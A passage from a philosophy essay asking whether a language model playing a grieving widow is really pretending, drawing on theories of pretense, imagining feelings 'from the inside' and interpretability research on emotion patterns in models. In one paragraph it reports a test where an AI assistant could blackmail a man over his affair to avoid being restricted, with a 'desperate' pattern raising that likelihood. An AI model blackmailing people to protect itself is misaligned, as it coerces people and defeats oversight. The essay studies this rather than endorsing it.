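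This is close to what Nichols and Stich's model predicts of a pretender, whose premise shapes what she says without becoming one of her beliefs. It is also a better reason to call the widow's line pretense than how convincing the line sounds. But the probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. A model could also treat the aether as false without having any idea that it is only *playing* Darwin, and on Leslie's theory, pretending requires that idea.

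Behaviour could help to test this. Children who play with playdough cookies are surprised when an adult really bites one. Researchers could give a model control of an email account in the middle of the widow's scene and have her say that she must tell the bank about her husband's death. If the model then wrote to a real bank, it would be treating the pretence as real, like the adult who bites the playdough. Shanahan and colleagues observe that once role-play has real effects through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". The difference may not matter to the bank, but a player who loses track of what is real is no longer just pretending.

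### Imagining grief from the inside

A narrower argument for excluding the model concerns feelings. Someone can pretend to be a pirate by limping and growling, but the widow's line expresses a feeling, and perhaps nobody can pretend to feel something without imagining how it feels. Philosophers call this imagining "from the inside", as opposed to imagining how a grieving person looks or behaves. Langland-Hassan opens his book with a similar thought, asking how someone who had lost her imagination could pretend to be a bodybuilder. On his own theory, imagining being a bodybuilder takes only ordinary mental states. But if imagining from the inside requires an imagined feeling, and Kind is right to count such feelings as images, a model without imagery can't do it.

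Deception is a difficult case for this argument. A woman might weep at a rich stranger's funeral, hoping for a share of the estate, and spend the whole service working out how much she will get. She is pretending to grieve, even though she is imagining only the money.

Technical acting raises the same problem. On the two-hundredth night of a play, an actor may catch her breath on the word "funeral" because it worked on the previous 199 nights. Her performance might be better if she also imagined grief, but she is still pretending when she doesn't.

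Both women have presumably been sad before, and may be drawing on that experience without noticing. A person born unable to feel pain is a better test. She could clutch her ankle and howl to get out of a cross-country run, having learned from other children how people act when they sprain an ankle. She can't imagine pain from the inside because she has never felt it, but she would still be pretending to be in pain.

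A defender could still say that she has felt *something* unpleasant, and that a pretender must have had some experience to work from. No human case can refute this, because everyone has felt something. But the claim is now that only conscious beings can pretend. On that view, a model might be unable to pretend because it isn't conscious, rather than because it lacks imagery.

Copying the outward signs of a feeling isn't enough for pretending either. A parrot that repeats "I have not slept since the funeral" isn't pretending, and neither is a toddler who copies her aunt's sigh without knowing what it means. The woman at the stranger's funeral also feels no grief, but she is pretending, because she knows how grief affects people and wants to pass for someone who has it.

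The model resembles her in what it knows. If a user asks the model about breakfast while it is playing a widow, it may answer that it made two cups of coffee and poured one away, an answer a parrot couldn't come up with. Whether the model *wants* to pass for a widow is the same question about intentions as before.

The model may also have more than a list of outward signs to work with. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and found a characteristic pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The pattern for "sad" made words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely. These patterns affected what the model did. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail a man over his affair to stop him from restricting it, strengthening the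 "desperate" pattern made an early version of the model more likely to do so.

The model used one set of patterns for the speaker's emotions and another for those of the other person in the conversation, whether the speaker was the Assistant, the user or a character in a story. If a text-only model works the same way, then when it plays the widow, it would represent her sadness as the speaker's, and this would shape what she said next. This is a little like taking her point of view, but it isn't imagining her grief from the inside unless there is something it is like for the model. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings don't imply that the model feels anything.

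### A flatter widow

Even if the model can pretend, a lack of imagery might make its portrayal of a widow dull, just as a father's boredom can make a pretend tea party dull.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models do tend to be dull. They stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from that point on. At 3,846 decision points, they compared what each character did with what the model chose without the character's persona. They also compared the new stories with the original continuations. The models followed their personas throughout and the characters stayed recognizable, but the stories all became flatter and cooler and left their tensions unresolved.

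The model still seems to be pretending, but less richly. In this it resembles the readers with aphantasia, who followed a story as well as anyone but felt less involved in it. But the resemblance doesn't show that missing imagery is the cause. Developers train models to be calm and helpful, which could also make their stories duller, and most people would write duller continuations than a published author too. To find out, researchers could train two otherwise similar models, one on text alone and one on text and pictures, and compare how rich their continuations of the same story are.
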